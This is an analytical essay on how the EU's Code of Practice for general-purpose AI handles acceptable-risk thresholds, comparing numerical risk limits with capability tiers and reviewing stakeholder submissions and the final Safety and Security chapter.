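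Advocates of numbers could also use CDT's complaint about "unclear likelihood" to support their case. If every provider had to state how probable it thought a biological attack was, the public could judge whether that danger deserved more attention than the discrimination CDT wanted addressed. The figures would at least have made the two camps' disagreement about priorities more specific.

### How strong the argument is

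None of these groups' documents sets out the full argument for a numerical limit, so it has to be pieced together. A company that has fixed its limit in advance cannot change it to suit a launch. Outsiders can check the numbers and compare them across companies. Public authorities already state in numbers how much risk they will tolerate in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

A company that sets a numerical limit in advance cannot easily reinterpret it when a launch is near. Suppose a company has promised not to release a model that gives "significant help" to people trying to build a biological weapon. A week before the launch, a trial shows that 12 per cent of untrained volunteers complete the laboratory work with the model's help, when the company had expected 3 per cent. Managers who have already planned the launch will find reasons to call 12 per cent insignificant. If the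 company had set a limit of 5 per cent beforehand, they would have to delay the release or openly break the rule.

But this argument supports any clear limit, including a capability threshold. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same argument for the capability tiers in the final Code, which require companies to decide beforehand rather than use their discretion around the time of deployment. Advocates need a further reason why the limit should be a probability of harm. One is that a risk threshold covers every route to disaster, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas a capability threshold covers only one.

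A risk threshold also shifts pressure from the limit to the risk estimate, because changing an assumption can bring a model under a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A company expects 40 attempts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and expects 1 in 20 successes to kill that many people. Its estimate is 1 in 5,000 per year, so the model fails. If the company's analysts reconsider and decide that 15 attempts a year is more realistic, the estimate drops to about 1 in 13,000 and the model passes.

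A numerical limit still helps, because a change to the estimate leaves a record. An official can ask why 40 became 15 and demand the evidence, which is a better question than whether 12 per cent is "significant". This benefit depends on someone outside the company seeing both estimates and on the limit staying the same. A company that wrote its own limit can usually rewrite it. Commitment in advance is therefore a good argument for a number set by the Code or the AI Office, but a much weaker one for letting each provider publish its own.

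Companies' risk limits can likewise be compared only if someone specifies which harm counts, over what period, and whether the limit applies to a model or to a company. For example, Company A might accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 for each of its five models, while Company B accepts 1 in 2,000 for all its models together. Company B appears to accept five times as much risk, but if the risks of Company A's models are independent, Company A's total is also about 1 in 2,000. The common scale in the second draft could have supplied these definitions without prescribing the value of the limit, which is one reason its deletion mattered.

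The AI Office may need comparable numbers less than outsiders do. Marcus, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the number of models covered by the systemic-risk rules at around 25, and the Drafters expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under the rules at any one time. Officials could read that many justifications in full and judge which company was the most lenient, even if every company used different terms. Journalists, researchers and rival firms do not receive the full documents, so a figure in a common unit would be far more useful to them than a prose summary.

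An outside laboratory can check the result of a trial with volunteers by repeating it, but it cannot observe a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000. It has to examine the assumptions behind that estimate, and people disagree about how far those can be trusted. The limit is a judgment about how much danger somebody is prepared to impose on others rather than a measurement, so people without technical training can have an opinion on it. They may think that a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is far too high.

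The best reason for stating acceptable risk in numbers seems to be that the people who would die in a catastrophe could see how much risk a company has accepted on their behalf. They have no say in the company's Framework, and they cannot tell from a phrase such as "unacceptable risk" what the company has accepted. Some of them might answer, like ALLAI, that nobody should run such risks at all, but they would at least know what they were refusing. A numerical limit would also embarrass whoever had to sign it, which may help explain why few people have proposed one.

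In the industries used for comparison, a public authority sets the tolerable risk, and the operator has to show that it stays below that level. This precedent supports a limit set from outside the company, as in the measure that Uuk and colleagues tested, but it gives little support to a rule under which each provider picks its own number. Relying on it also means assuming that engineers can estimate the risk of an AI model about as well as that of a reactor or an aircraft. Opponents of fixed numbers made their strongest arguments against this assumption.

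## The case against fixing numbers in the Code

Some of the most careful doubts about the risk estimates came from researchers who wanted companies to set risk thresholds. Model providers and their associations attacked the drafts on other grounds, mainly that the Code prescribed too much, and they said very little in their public papers about how much risk is acceptable.

### Thresholds that inform a decision without making it

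Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a detailed version of the researchers' position. All three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and they published the paper in June 2024, shortly before work on the Code began. They write that a risk threshold is in theory the ideal way to decide when a model needs more safety measures, because it refers to the harm itself. A capability threshold refers to a proxy, so a company may pick an ability that turns out to be harmless. Risk thresholds can also express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which makes a company less likely to accept, without noticing, ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

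They would still not use a risk threshold alone to decide whether a company may release a model, because they consider the estimates too unreliable. In 2024 there was little data from past incidents, so analysts had to rely on modelling and expert judgement. Rare disasters and unforeseen dangers are hard to estimate in any industry, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. To calculate the yearly probability of a deadly attack, an analyst also needs to combine knowledge that companies and governments hold separately. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack and how capable those people are.

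Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, a description of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Evaluators then test each new AI model for that capability. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

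The hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000 a year can be converted into a test for new models. Suppose there are 20 attempted attacks a year, and one in 20 successful attacks kills at least 1,000 people. The limit then allows each attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Suppose analysts also conclude that attackers would have that chance with a model that helps 5 per cent of untrained volunteers complete the laboratory work. The company then only has to check whether each new model exceeds the 5 per cent mark.

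Companies that set capability thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so, according to Koessler and colleagues. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. It could presumably also make one too lenient, if there are more attackers than the company expects.

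Even in this supporting role, the risk threshold "should only inform, but not determine" the decision. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the risk estimates, either because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues also see a more direct use, in which a company whose estimate exceeded the risk threshold might have to run further tests or notify its board or the regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

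Their argument therefore allows for a number in the Code. The Drafters could have required any provider whose risk estimate exceeded 1 in 10,000 to notify the AI Office and explain itself, without forbidding the model's release. None of the three drafts contained such a rule.

### Do capability thresholds avoid the problem?

Capability thresholds still depend on uncertain estimates. In the example, the 5 per cent mark depends on the assumption of 20 attempts a year. If the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the chance of success that the limit allows ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the right test score is just as uncertain. Choosing 5 per cent without a calculation leaves the assumption in place but unstated. Koessler and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that companies have a reason to produce low estimates in either case, although the effect on a release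 is less obvious when the estimates only help to set a capability threshold.

Capability thresholds let analysts make the uncertain risk estimate long before a launch depends on it, which gives outsiders time to criticise it. Close to the launch, the argument is then about a test result. If the risk estimate itself decides the release, analysts have to produce it when managers have the most to lose from a high figure. This seems to me a good reason to base the final decision on capability thresholds, but not a reason to drop the risk threshold behind them.

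Advocates of numbers can also reply that a provider unable to estimate a risk has weak grounds for calling it acceptable. A company that cannot tell whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million does not know that the risk is small. In a recital of the final chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the "lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". But the recital concludes only that providers should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks, not that they should hold back a model.

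Taken literally, the reply would rule out every new kind of model, since nobody has data on a model that does not exist yet. Under a weaker and more convincing version, a provider with a very wide estimate should judge the model by the upper end of the range or add a larger safety margin. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a choice between two errors, stopping a safe model and releasing a dangerous one. The more a regulator fears the second error, the stricter its threshold should be.

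The Drafters would also have had to choose the number, and other industries do not agree on one. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, a British limit for the transport of dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. Drafters who wanted to copy an existing limit would have had to explain their choice from a range that spans a factor of 100,000.

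Koessler and colleagues conclude from this difficulty that the discussion should start soon. Companies already decide how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, whether or not they say so. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but consider regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define them.

### An author who became a Vice-Chair

Markus Anderljung, the third author, later became a Vice-Chair and so one of the nine Drafters of the Safety and Security chapter. At least one Drafter therefore knew the arguments for risk thresholds well and had said publicly that, for now, decisions should rely mainly on capability thresholds. The drafts partly fit that view, since they let providers define their tiers by what a model can do.

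This does not show that Anderljung proposed the arrangement, or that the other Drafters accepted it for his reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their own capability thresholds, so the Drafters could have taken the idea from those companies. The drafts also did not require the paper's first step, which is to settle how much risk is acceptable before choosing a capability tier.

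The paper points out that the AI Act requires measures to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk, and says that risk thresholds are one way to ensure this. It does not suggest that its authors saw a legal obstacle.

### What Microsoft and Google asked for

The large companies had accepted thresholds in principle before the drafting began. At the AI summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to state the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. They could define that point by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, much as the Code's drafts later allowed. Their dispute during the drafting was over how closely the Code should direct their work.

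Microsoft commented on the second draft in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025) and on the third in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Neither paper carries the company's name, but its German subsidiary filed both in the German parliament's lobby register. Microsoft's register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that the company sent them to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

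In the first paper, Microsoft asked for "outcome-oriented and less prescriptive" measures. It objected to the performance indicator that fixed a percentage of engineering hours, because this could lock in current methods of assessing risk when companies should be developing better ones. It also opposed detailed security rules, reports every six months and "non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators. It did not comment on the unacceptable tier or the common scale. But the paper is only two pages long, and Microsoft sent the ministry a ten-page paper on the same day, so the omission is weak evidence of its full position.

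The second paper does not discuss risk limits either, but two of its requests would have affected them. In one, Microsoft asked for outside assessment to be voluntary because, it said, the science of evaluating AI is "nascent" and there are few qualified assessors. If the science is nascent, a company's own tests are open to the same doubt, and the company also has an interest in the result.

Microsoft also wanted harmful manipulation removed from the main list of risks, because that risk depends heavily on how firms build a model into their products. Tiers were mandatory only for risks on that list, so the change would have freed providers from setting a tier of unacceptable risk for manipulation, although Microsoft did not present its request as being about tiers.

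A numerical limit would have suited the request for outcome-oriented rules better than much of the second draft did. It sets how much risk may remain and lets the company decide how to meet the limit. Koessler and colleagues count this among the advantages of risk thresholds, because regulators need not specify safety measures that may soon be out of date. Microsoft may still have opposed such a limit, since a company can favour outcome-based rules without wanting anyone else to choose the outcome. But its published arguments were mostly about procedures, access and paperwork, and they do not count against a limit on risk.

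Google made similar complaints about the second draft in an unsigned paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* (2025), which it sent to German officials on 17 February 2025. The evidence that Google wrote it is again a register entry, Google's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Google called the rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous" and said that the performance indicators "set perverse incentives".

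Google recommended classifying models by "bands or categories" rather than "precise counts", but it was discussing what companies must disclose, such as the number of parameters in a model, not acceptable risk. As with Microsoft, the summary covers only part of what Google submitted. The register also lists a 102-page paper that Google sent in January.

### The industry associations

In its published survey answers on the first draft, ACT, the app developers' association, suggested familiar terms such as "low," "medium," and "high" when the Drafters asked what the tiers of severity should be. It also thought that predetermined tiers "may not always be appropriate" and wanted companies to be free to adapt to the foreseeable risks of a model's intended uses. That test could exclude the foreseeable disasters for which people most want a limit, such as a biological attack, because no provider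 intends its model to be used for one.

ACT also asked the Drafters to delete the whole measure on the conditions under which a provider would or would not go ahead with a model. It argued that nobody could list all such conditions without being able to predict the future, and that the list was unnecessary because a failed risk assessment would already be a reason to stop. But a model can fail an assessment only against some standard, and the tiers were supposed to provide one. ACT opposed fixed tiers and preferred to describe tiers in words, but it never mentioned a numerical risk threshold, and it does not represent the companies that train the largest models.

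Other industry statements were about paperwork and legal certainty. Twelve associations complained in an open letter that the third draft still required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. On the day the final Code appeared, Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, criticised its assessment duties as very extensive but vaguely worded. A numerical threshold would have been less vague, but Bitkom did not ask for one.

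When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025) also reports that Google signed with reservations about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets. Neither company's quoted objections concerned numerical limits. Meta has continued to press for changes. Facebook Germany's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), a lobby-register entry, calls in general terms for officials to revise the Code and harmonise it with related rules.

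### Brundage and Ball

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, wrote as individuals and were friendlier to the project. In *On the EU AI Code of Practice*, they asked the Drafters in November 2024 to limit the list of systemic risks to those developers can measure before release. They wanted companies to measure these risks by "objective criteria (formal evaluations)". They were asking for measurable rules, but formal evaluations mostly test what a model can do, so the request points towards capability thresholds.

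They did mention one figure, suggesting that future additions to the list be limited to extreme risks, for example those equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage. This minimum severity would help determine which risks a provider has to assess, but not how likely such damage can become before the provider must stop.

Brundage and Ball also wanted companies to judge each model by the risk it adds to that of models already available. A numerical limit on added risk would need a fixed baseline. Otherwise, if each new model may add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a catastrophe, ten successive models can add about 1 in 10,000 while each stays within the limit. Koessler and colleagues also prefer to count added risk where a danger exists without AI, but they warn that it is unclear which existing models belong in the baseline. If a company may also include models its competitors are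 expected to release, each company can use the others to excuse its own recklessness.

Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, disagreed with those who thought the rules impossible to follow. He estimated that a large company already taking reasonable precautions would need to add at most one programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer. His main exception was the 75 per cent target for engineering hours, which he wanted the Drafters to scrap. His estimate is evidence that the draft as a whole was workable, but he did not discuss the common scale for tiers, so it is not evidence that companies could have put their risks on one scale.

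He also criticised an indicator that required a company's assessments of its own compliance to "yield a positive result", because it would tempt companies to bias those assessments. Companies face the same temptation whenever they need a favourable risk estimate to release a model. As a partial remedy, Koessler and colleagues propose assigning each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the agent, to a different assessor. An assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the total towards the answer the company wants.

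Brundage hoped that society would eventually become resilient enough for regulators to worry less about absolute thresholds, such as the ability to produce biological weapons, though he called this an unproven hypothesis. If it proved right, a fixed capability threshold would become too strict as defences improved. A risk threshold could stay the same, because better defences would lower the estimated risk.

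### Lobbying and the Drafters' account

Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which draws on interviews with insiders, the groups write that Meta's top lobbyist ruled out signing the second draft without significant changes. Google cast doubt on its own participation.

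The third draft then dropped both the common scale and the performance indicators. Microsoft, Google and Brundage had all criticised the indicators, and some of the Drafters' reasons for removing them resembled these criticisms. The criticisms plausibly influenced the decision, but the Drafters could have seen the faults for themselves. There is less evidence of influence on the removal of the common scale, because none of these industry papers includes a request to remove it.

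In their joint statement of July 2025, published with the final Code, the Drafters wrote that the chapter had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but they did not say what these were. A limit on acceptable risk may have been among them, since some people hold that only the legislature should set one. This is a guess, because the only threshold the Drafters discussed was the 10^25 figure for training computation. They all signed the statement jointly, so it is not evidence of what Anderljung or any other Drafter thought about numerical limits.

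Most of the statement is about what the Commission should do next. The Drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with much higher pay for technical experts. A numerical limit would need that kind of staff. Koessler and colleagues warn that a regulator that imposes risk thresholds has to check every company's estimates and may have to produce its own. The Drafters also asked for regular reviews of the chapter, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews.

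## How the final chapter decides whether a risk is acceptable

The final Safety and Security chapter requires every Signatory to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable, justify that decision to the AI Office, and hold the model back if the risks are unacceptable. It leaves each Signatory to decide what "acceptable" means. The 35-entry glossary doesn't define the word, and it circularly defines acceptance criteria as the criteria Signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable.

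The Drafters did put numbers elsewhere in the chapter. For example, a provider's plan to protect its model from theft must account for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The chapter has no similar figure for the harm that a model may cause.

### The Framework comes first

A Signatory starts by writing a Framework. Under Measure 1.1, the Framework must describe and justify the Signatory's acceptance criteria, including its tiers, and outline the safeguards needed at each tier. It must also forecast when the Signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions stated. The Framework must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model, but the Signatory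 does not have to give them any influence.

The provider must confirm the Framework through its own approval procedures at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If a provider uses all the time allowed for its first Framework, officials have about a week to read the tiers before the release.

### From a scenario to an estimate

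For each risk it identifies, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and then models them. Samwald and colleagues define risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. For example, a criminal gang might use the AI model to find a flaw in common software, break into several hospitals and lock their records. The risk model would divide this attack into steps and identify those where the AI model makes a difference. Measure 3.3 makes this work compulsory and requires methods that are at least state of the art, but it does not name any.

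Measure 3.4 then requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of the harm rather than rely on test scores alone. Henry Papadatos, who wrote the AI Frontiers article on the Code, considers this a major advance because companies typically compare test results with a capability threshold without estimating the risk itself.

A provider's risk estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a single word such as "moderate" is allowed. A reader can't tell from that word whether the provider expects frequent minor attacks or a rare disaster. The third draft had told providers to use numbers where possible and appropriate, so on this point the final text gives advocates of numerical estimates less than the draft did.

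Semi-quantitative estimates lie in between. Campos describes them as orders of magnitude or intervals, such as a 1 to 10 per cent chance that somebody misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. He thinks some companies already make such estimates but keep them private for fear of bad publicity. He expects that governments will see them under the Code, but that the public probably won't, at least in the short term.

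Providers can choose the format of a risk estimate, but even a one-word estimate has to come from methods that are at least state of the art. The glossary defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. If numerical risk models become the forefront, a provider that still relies on a panel's impressions could fall below the standard without any change to the Code's text. Campos expects the AI Office to occasionally update what counts as state of the art, though Measure 3.4 does not assign it that task. This leaves open whether the numbers would be reliable enough.

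### Tiers without a line marked "unacceptable"

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to compare its findings with tiers for four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, which stayed on the list although Microsoft wanted it removed. For any other risk it identifies, the provider may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

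The provider must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The provider may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics to the definition. For example, it could define a tier as the point at which a model can take over a company network unaided and the estimated yearly probability of a €1 billion attack exceeds 1 per cent.

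A tier defined only by the 1 per cent figure would not qualify, because it would not mention a capability. The third draft allowed providers to define a tier by a numerical risk estimate alone. The final text still lets them adopt a quantitative risk threshold for these four risks, but only in addition to capability tiers.

The final chapter also dropped the requirement, present in all three drafts, for at least one tier at which the risk was intolerable or unacceptable. Measure 4.1 instead requires a tier that the model has not reached, and the provider does not have to label it unacceptable. The Drafters gave no reason for this change in the chapter. The new requirement presumably makes the provider plan ahead, since it has to forecast when the model will reach that tier and say what safeguards it would then need. But if a model reaches the highest tier, the provider can meet the requirement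 by adding another above it.

The provider must still explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and justify how that use "ensures" that they are. A provider that kept adding tiers and releasing models would need an argument for each release, but it would not have to fix in advance a point at which it would stop.

The justification must cover each risk separately and also the "overall systemic risk". The overall risk is hard to assess with capability tiers alone, because a provider cannot add a score on a hacking test to a score on a test of laboratory skills. It could add the yearly probability of each risk killing 1,000 people, at least roughly, if those probabilities are small. The chapter does not require a unit for this total, though the common scale that the Drafters deleted after the second draft might have supplied one.

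The chapter still requires more than qualitative judgement, because the risk tiers under Measure 4.1 must be measurable. A provider whose highest cyber tier is "the model becomes dangerous" has not complied. The glossary doesn't define "measurable", but a yes-or-no test, such as whether a model can break into a given network without help, would probably qualify. However, none of the chapter's measures sets a level above which risk is unacceptable.

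### The safety margin and the decision

When a provider applies its criteria, Measure 4.1 requires it to include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, or that users get around the safeguards. The second draft called for a "considerable" margin. The final text does not specify the margin's size or a method for setting it, and it does not explain how to add a margin to an estimate such as "moderate".

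Under Measure 4.2, signatories will only proceed with developing a model, placing it on the market or using it if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they have not, or if they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding.

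The first draft let a provider make a cost-benefit case for exceeding its own limit, but Measure 4.2 contains no such exception. A provider that thinks its model's benefits justify more risk would have to make that case earlier, when it sets its tiers, which Measure 4.1 does not expressly forbid.

Anthropic's policy, as Campos describes it, lets the company use temporary safeguards instead of stopping if it reaches a threshold before its long-term safeguards are ready. He reads Measure 4.2 as ruling this out, but he is right only if the risk is still unacceptable by the company's own criteria with the temporary safeguards in place. Measure 4.2 lets a provider continue after adding safeguards and reassessing the model, and it does not require those safeguards to be permanent.

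Measure 7.2 then requires the provider's Model Report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with details of the safety margins, and a description of how the provider made the decision. The provider must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions arises, for instance because criminals find a reliable way around the model's refusals, the provider normally has to update the report.

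The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the provider's reasons for accepting the risks, so the Office should have those reasons, though it does not have to approve them, even while it is still waiting for most of the test results.

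### Quantitative guarantees as a safeguard

Measure 5.1 lists examples of safety mitigations, such as filtering the training data, giving access only to vetted users and, in point 6, "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". Point 6 does not set a numerical limit. A provider may choose from the list or use something else, as long as its safeguards are appropriate and robust enough against people who try to defeat them.

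A guarantee of this kind would put an upper limit on how often a model does something, and would need strong evidence. Even if a model gave usable help with at most one in a million requests for attack code, attackers who sent 5 million automated requests could still expect up to five useful answers.

The phrase goes back at least to Measure 11.1 of the second draft. No published submission from the drafting period is known to have proposed it, so the evidence doesn't support crediting it to the Future of Life Institute or any other group. The item is optional and sets no limit on harm, as in the second draft, so it is poor evidence that the campaign for numerical thresholds succeeded.

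### Two providers, one model

An invented example shows how much the provider's own choices matter. Two Signatories, Alder and Birch, have identical models and run the same cyber test, in which the model tries to take over 40 simulated company networks without human help. Each model takes over 14 of them.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Line for the high cyber tier | 10 networks | 24 networks |
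| Safety margin | 2 networks | 4 networks |
| Model counts as high-tier from | 8 networks | 20 networks |
| Next tier, not yet reached | 30 networks | The high tier itself |
| Risk estimate | 1–5% a year, €1–10 billion damage | "Unlikely", with "high" impact |
| Decision | Hold back until stronger safeguards work | Release with existing safeguards |

Both sets of tiers are measurable, refer to a capability and include a tier the model has not reached. Both estimates use a permitted format. The two companies may agree about how likely the harm is, since "unlikely" could well mean 1 to 5 per cent a year. They differ in how much risk they will tolerate, and the chapter contains no figure that would show either of them to be wrong.

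The AI Office could still question Birch's decision, most directly by challenging its justification. Birch has to show how a line at 24 networks ensures that the risk is acceptable. It would have to connect the score to harm, for example by explaining why a model that takes over 20 simulated networks would rarely succeed against real ones. Saying that 24 is a demanding score would not be enough. Officials can also use Measures 3.3 and 3.4 to ask which state-of-the-art method produced the word "unlikely". The acceptance decision must also take the results of the risk analysis into account, so Birch cannot rely on its test score alone.

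Officials can challenge the safety margin on more concrete grounds. Appendix 3 requires testers to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the provider's scenarios could, and it normally requires independent outside evaluators as well. Suppose the outside evaluators use better tools and the model takes over 21 networks, which is past the point at which Birch's own rules treat it as high-tier. Even if Birch's staff found a flaw in the outside test, officials could ask why a margin of four networks was enough when better tools had raised the result by seven.

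Officials could also rely on the word "appropriate", which applies to both the tiers and the margin. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. Alder's stricter line is some evidence of what a careful company would do. But best practice means what providers accept as best, so if most of them drew the line near 24, Birch could cite them in its defence. Birch could also argue that the definition covers methods and processes, not the height of a tier.

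Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report must compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more and, under Measure 10.1, can also request a record of the key decisions in Birch's risk assessment. Signatories also commit, in a recital, to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose and in accordance with AI Office guidance, which makes it harder for Birch to rely on a purely formal reading.

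All of these provisions let officials challenge Birch's reasons, but what officials could do about poor answers depends on their powers under the Act. Without a common limit, they have to argue that Birch's threshold of 24 networks is unjustified, even though Birch knows its model much better than they do.

Birch's choice could also affect its later models. Under Appendix 2, a model can become a "safe reference model" once the provider has found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has received the Model Report. The provider must also know the model well, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to doubt that the risks are acceptable. A later model that scores no higher and shows no materially greater risk may qualify as "similarly safe", in which case Birch would not have to commission outside evaluations or publish a summary for it. Models already on the market when the chapter came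 out can serve as reference models without an acceptance decision under the Code.

### How firmly the tiers bind, and other verdicts

The Drafters called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world" in their joint statement, reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition by one of the Vice-Chairs (Zacherl, 2025). Outside commentators were also mostly favourable and gave particular weight to the requirement that providers define their tiers in advance.

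Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) notes that providers determine the acceptable level of risk themselves, but argues that predefined criteria prevent them from freely adjusting their tolerance before a release. Papadatos also welcomes the advance commitment. Campos considers the word "measurable" the main novelty in this part of the chapter. He says no company had systematically said, for all its risks, that it would stop at, for example, 70 per cent on a given test, and that companies will now have to.

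These verdicts are somewhat too generous. Measure 4.1 requires a provider to set a measurable tier but not to promise to stop there, and a provider that reaches the tier may continue if it judges its safeguards good enough. A provider can also change its tiers. For example, Birch could raise its line from 24 networks to 30 after the bad result from the outside evaluators. With the same margin, the model would then count as high-tier only from 26, and a score of 21 would pass.

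Measure 1.3 lets a provider update its Framework "as appropriate". Birch would have to record in a changelog how and why it had moved the line, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. If it approved the change on a Monday and released the model on the Tuesday, officials might not see the new Framework until the following Monday. The two-week deadline in Measure 1.1 would prevent this if it also applies to updates, but the wording leaves that unclear. The AI Office could object that a change made to let a release go ahead is not "appropriate", and could use the changelog as evidence. Committing in advance therefore makes it more awkward to move the line, but not impossible.

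In his talk, Campos gave an example from before the Code applied. He said Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. He preferred this to breaking the commitment, but suspected that the company had found the original standard too hard to meet, and thought it should have said so.

Papadatos accepts that companies keep discretion over what counts as acceptable. He writes that standardised thresholds would be more consistent but are hard to define for every risk while the field is so young. He still wants future rules to work towards them, and cites the US aviation regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. So at least one supporter of explicit thresholds thought the chapter was a good step but did not settle the matter. Papadatos thanked Campos for comments on his draft, so their agreement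 should not count as two independent opinions.

Papadatos writes that companies must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, which would let outsiders examine the tiers. CSET's complaint of limited transparency is closer to the text, because Measure 10.2 requires publication only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Alder and Birch could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model without the public being able to compare their reasons.

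Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) review more than 40 regulatory documents from several parts of the world in *Global AI Governance Overview* and conclude that the Code gives companies "insufficient operational guidance" on risk assessment. They think it specifies what companies must measure but not how to measure it.

Two of the four passages they quote from the Code, on risk estimation and on tiers, are not in the final chapter and apparently come from the third draft. They therefore say the Code requires quantitative risk indicators and thresholds for unacceptable risk, but the final text requires neither. Their main complaint still holds for modelling and estimation, where the final measures are short and name no particular method. It is less fair to the rules on testing. For example, Appendix 3 describes suitable qualifications for evaluators and gives at least 20 business days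 as an appropriate time for most evaluations.

In August 2025, METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published a template Framework that draws mainly on the chapter. It has sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable and on forecasting when models will reach higher tiers, with example wording and placeholders for companies to complete. METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not necessarily reflect what METR considers a good framework.

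## Whether systemic risk can be estimated well enough

A numerical limit on risk is useful only if somebody can tell whether a model exceeds it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung doubted in 2024 that anyone could do this reliably, so they wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions but not determine them. Since then, researchers have built detailed numerical models of the harm that attackers could do with AI, mostly through cyberattacks. Their estimates are rough, and two groups of estimators can differ by a factor of ten. A rough estimate can still show whether a model exceeds the limit if it is far enough above or below it, so how precise an estimate must be depends on the limit.

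### How a quantitative risk model works

The method comes from older industries. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic use of probabilities to study reactor safety. Before that, the field took a cautious but qualitative approach, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two of the main tools engineers use. A fault tree starts with a failure and traces it back to its causes. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

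Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted these techniques to AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. All eight worked at SaferAI, including Campos and Papadatos, who both welcomed the Code's rules on risk estimation.

The modeller first chooses a scenario, made up of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations and kept those that were plausible, mostly common in the past, and likely to become easier with AI. Choosing scenarios is useful even without numbers. Campos complains that companies almost never publish the scenarios they worry about, which makes it hard for outsiders to criticise their thresholds.

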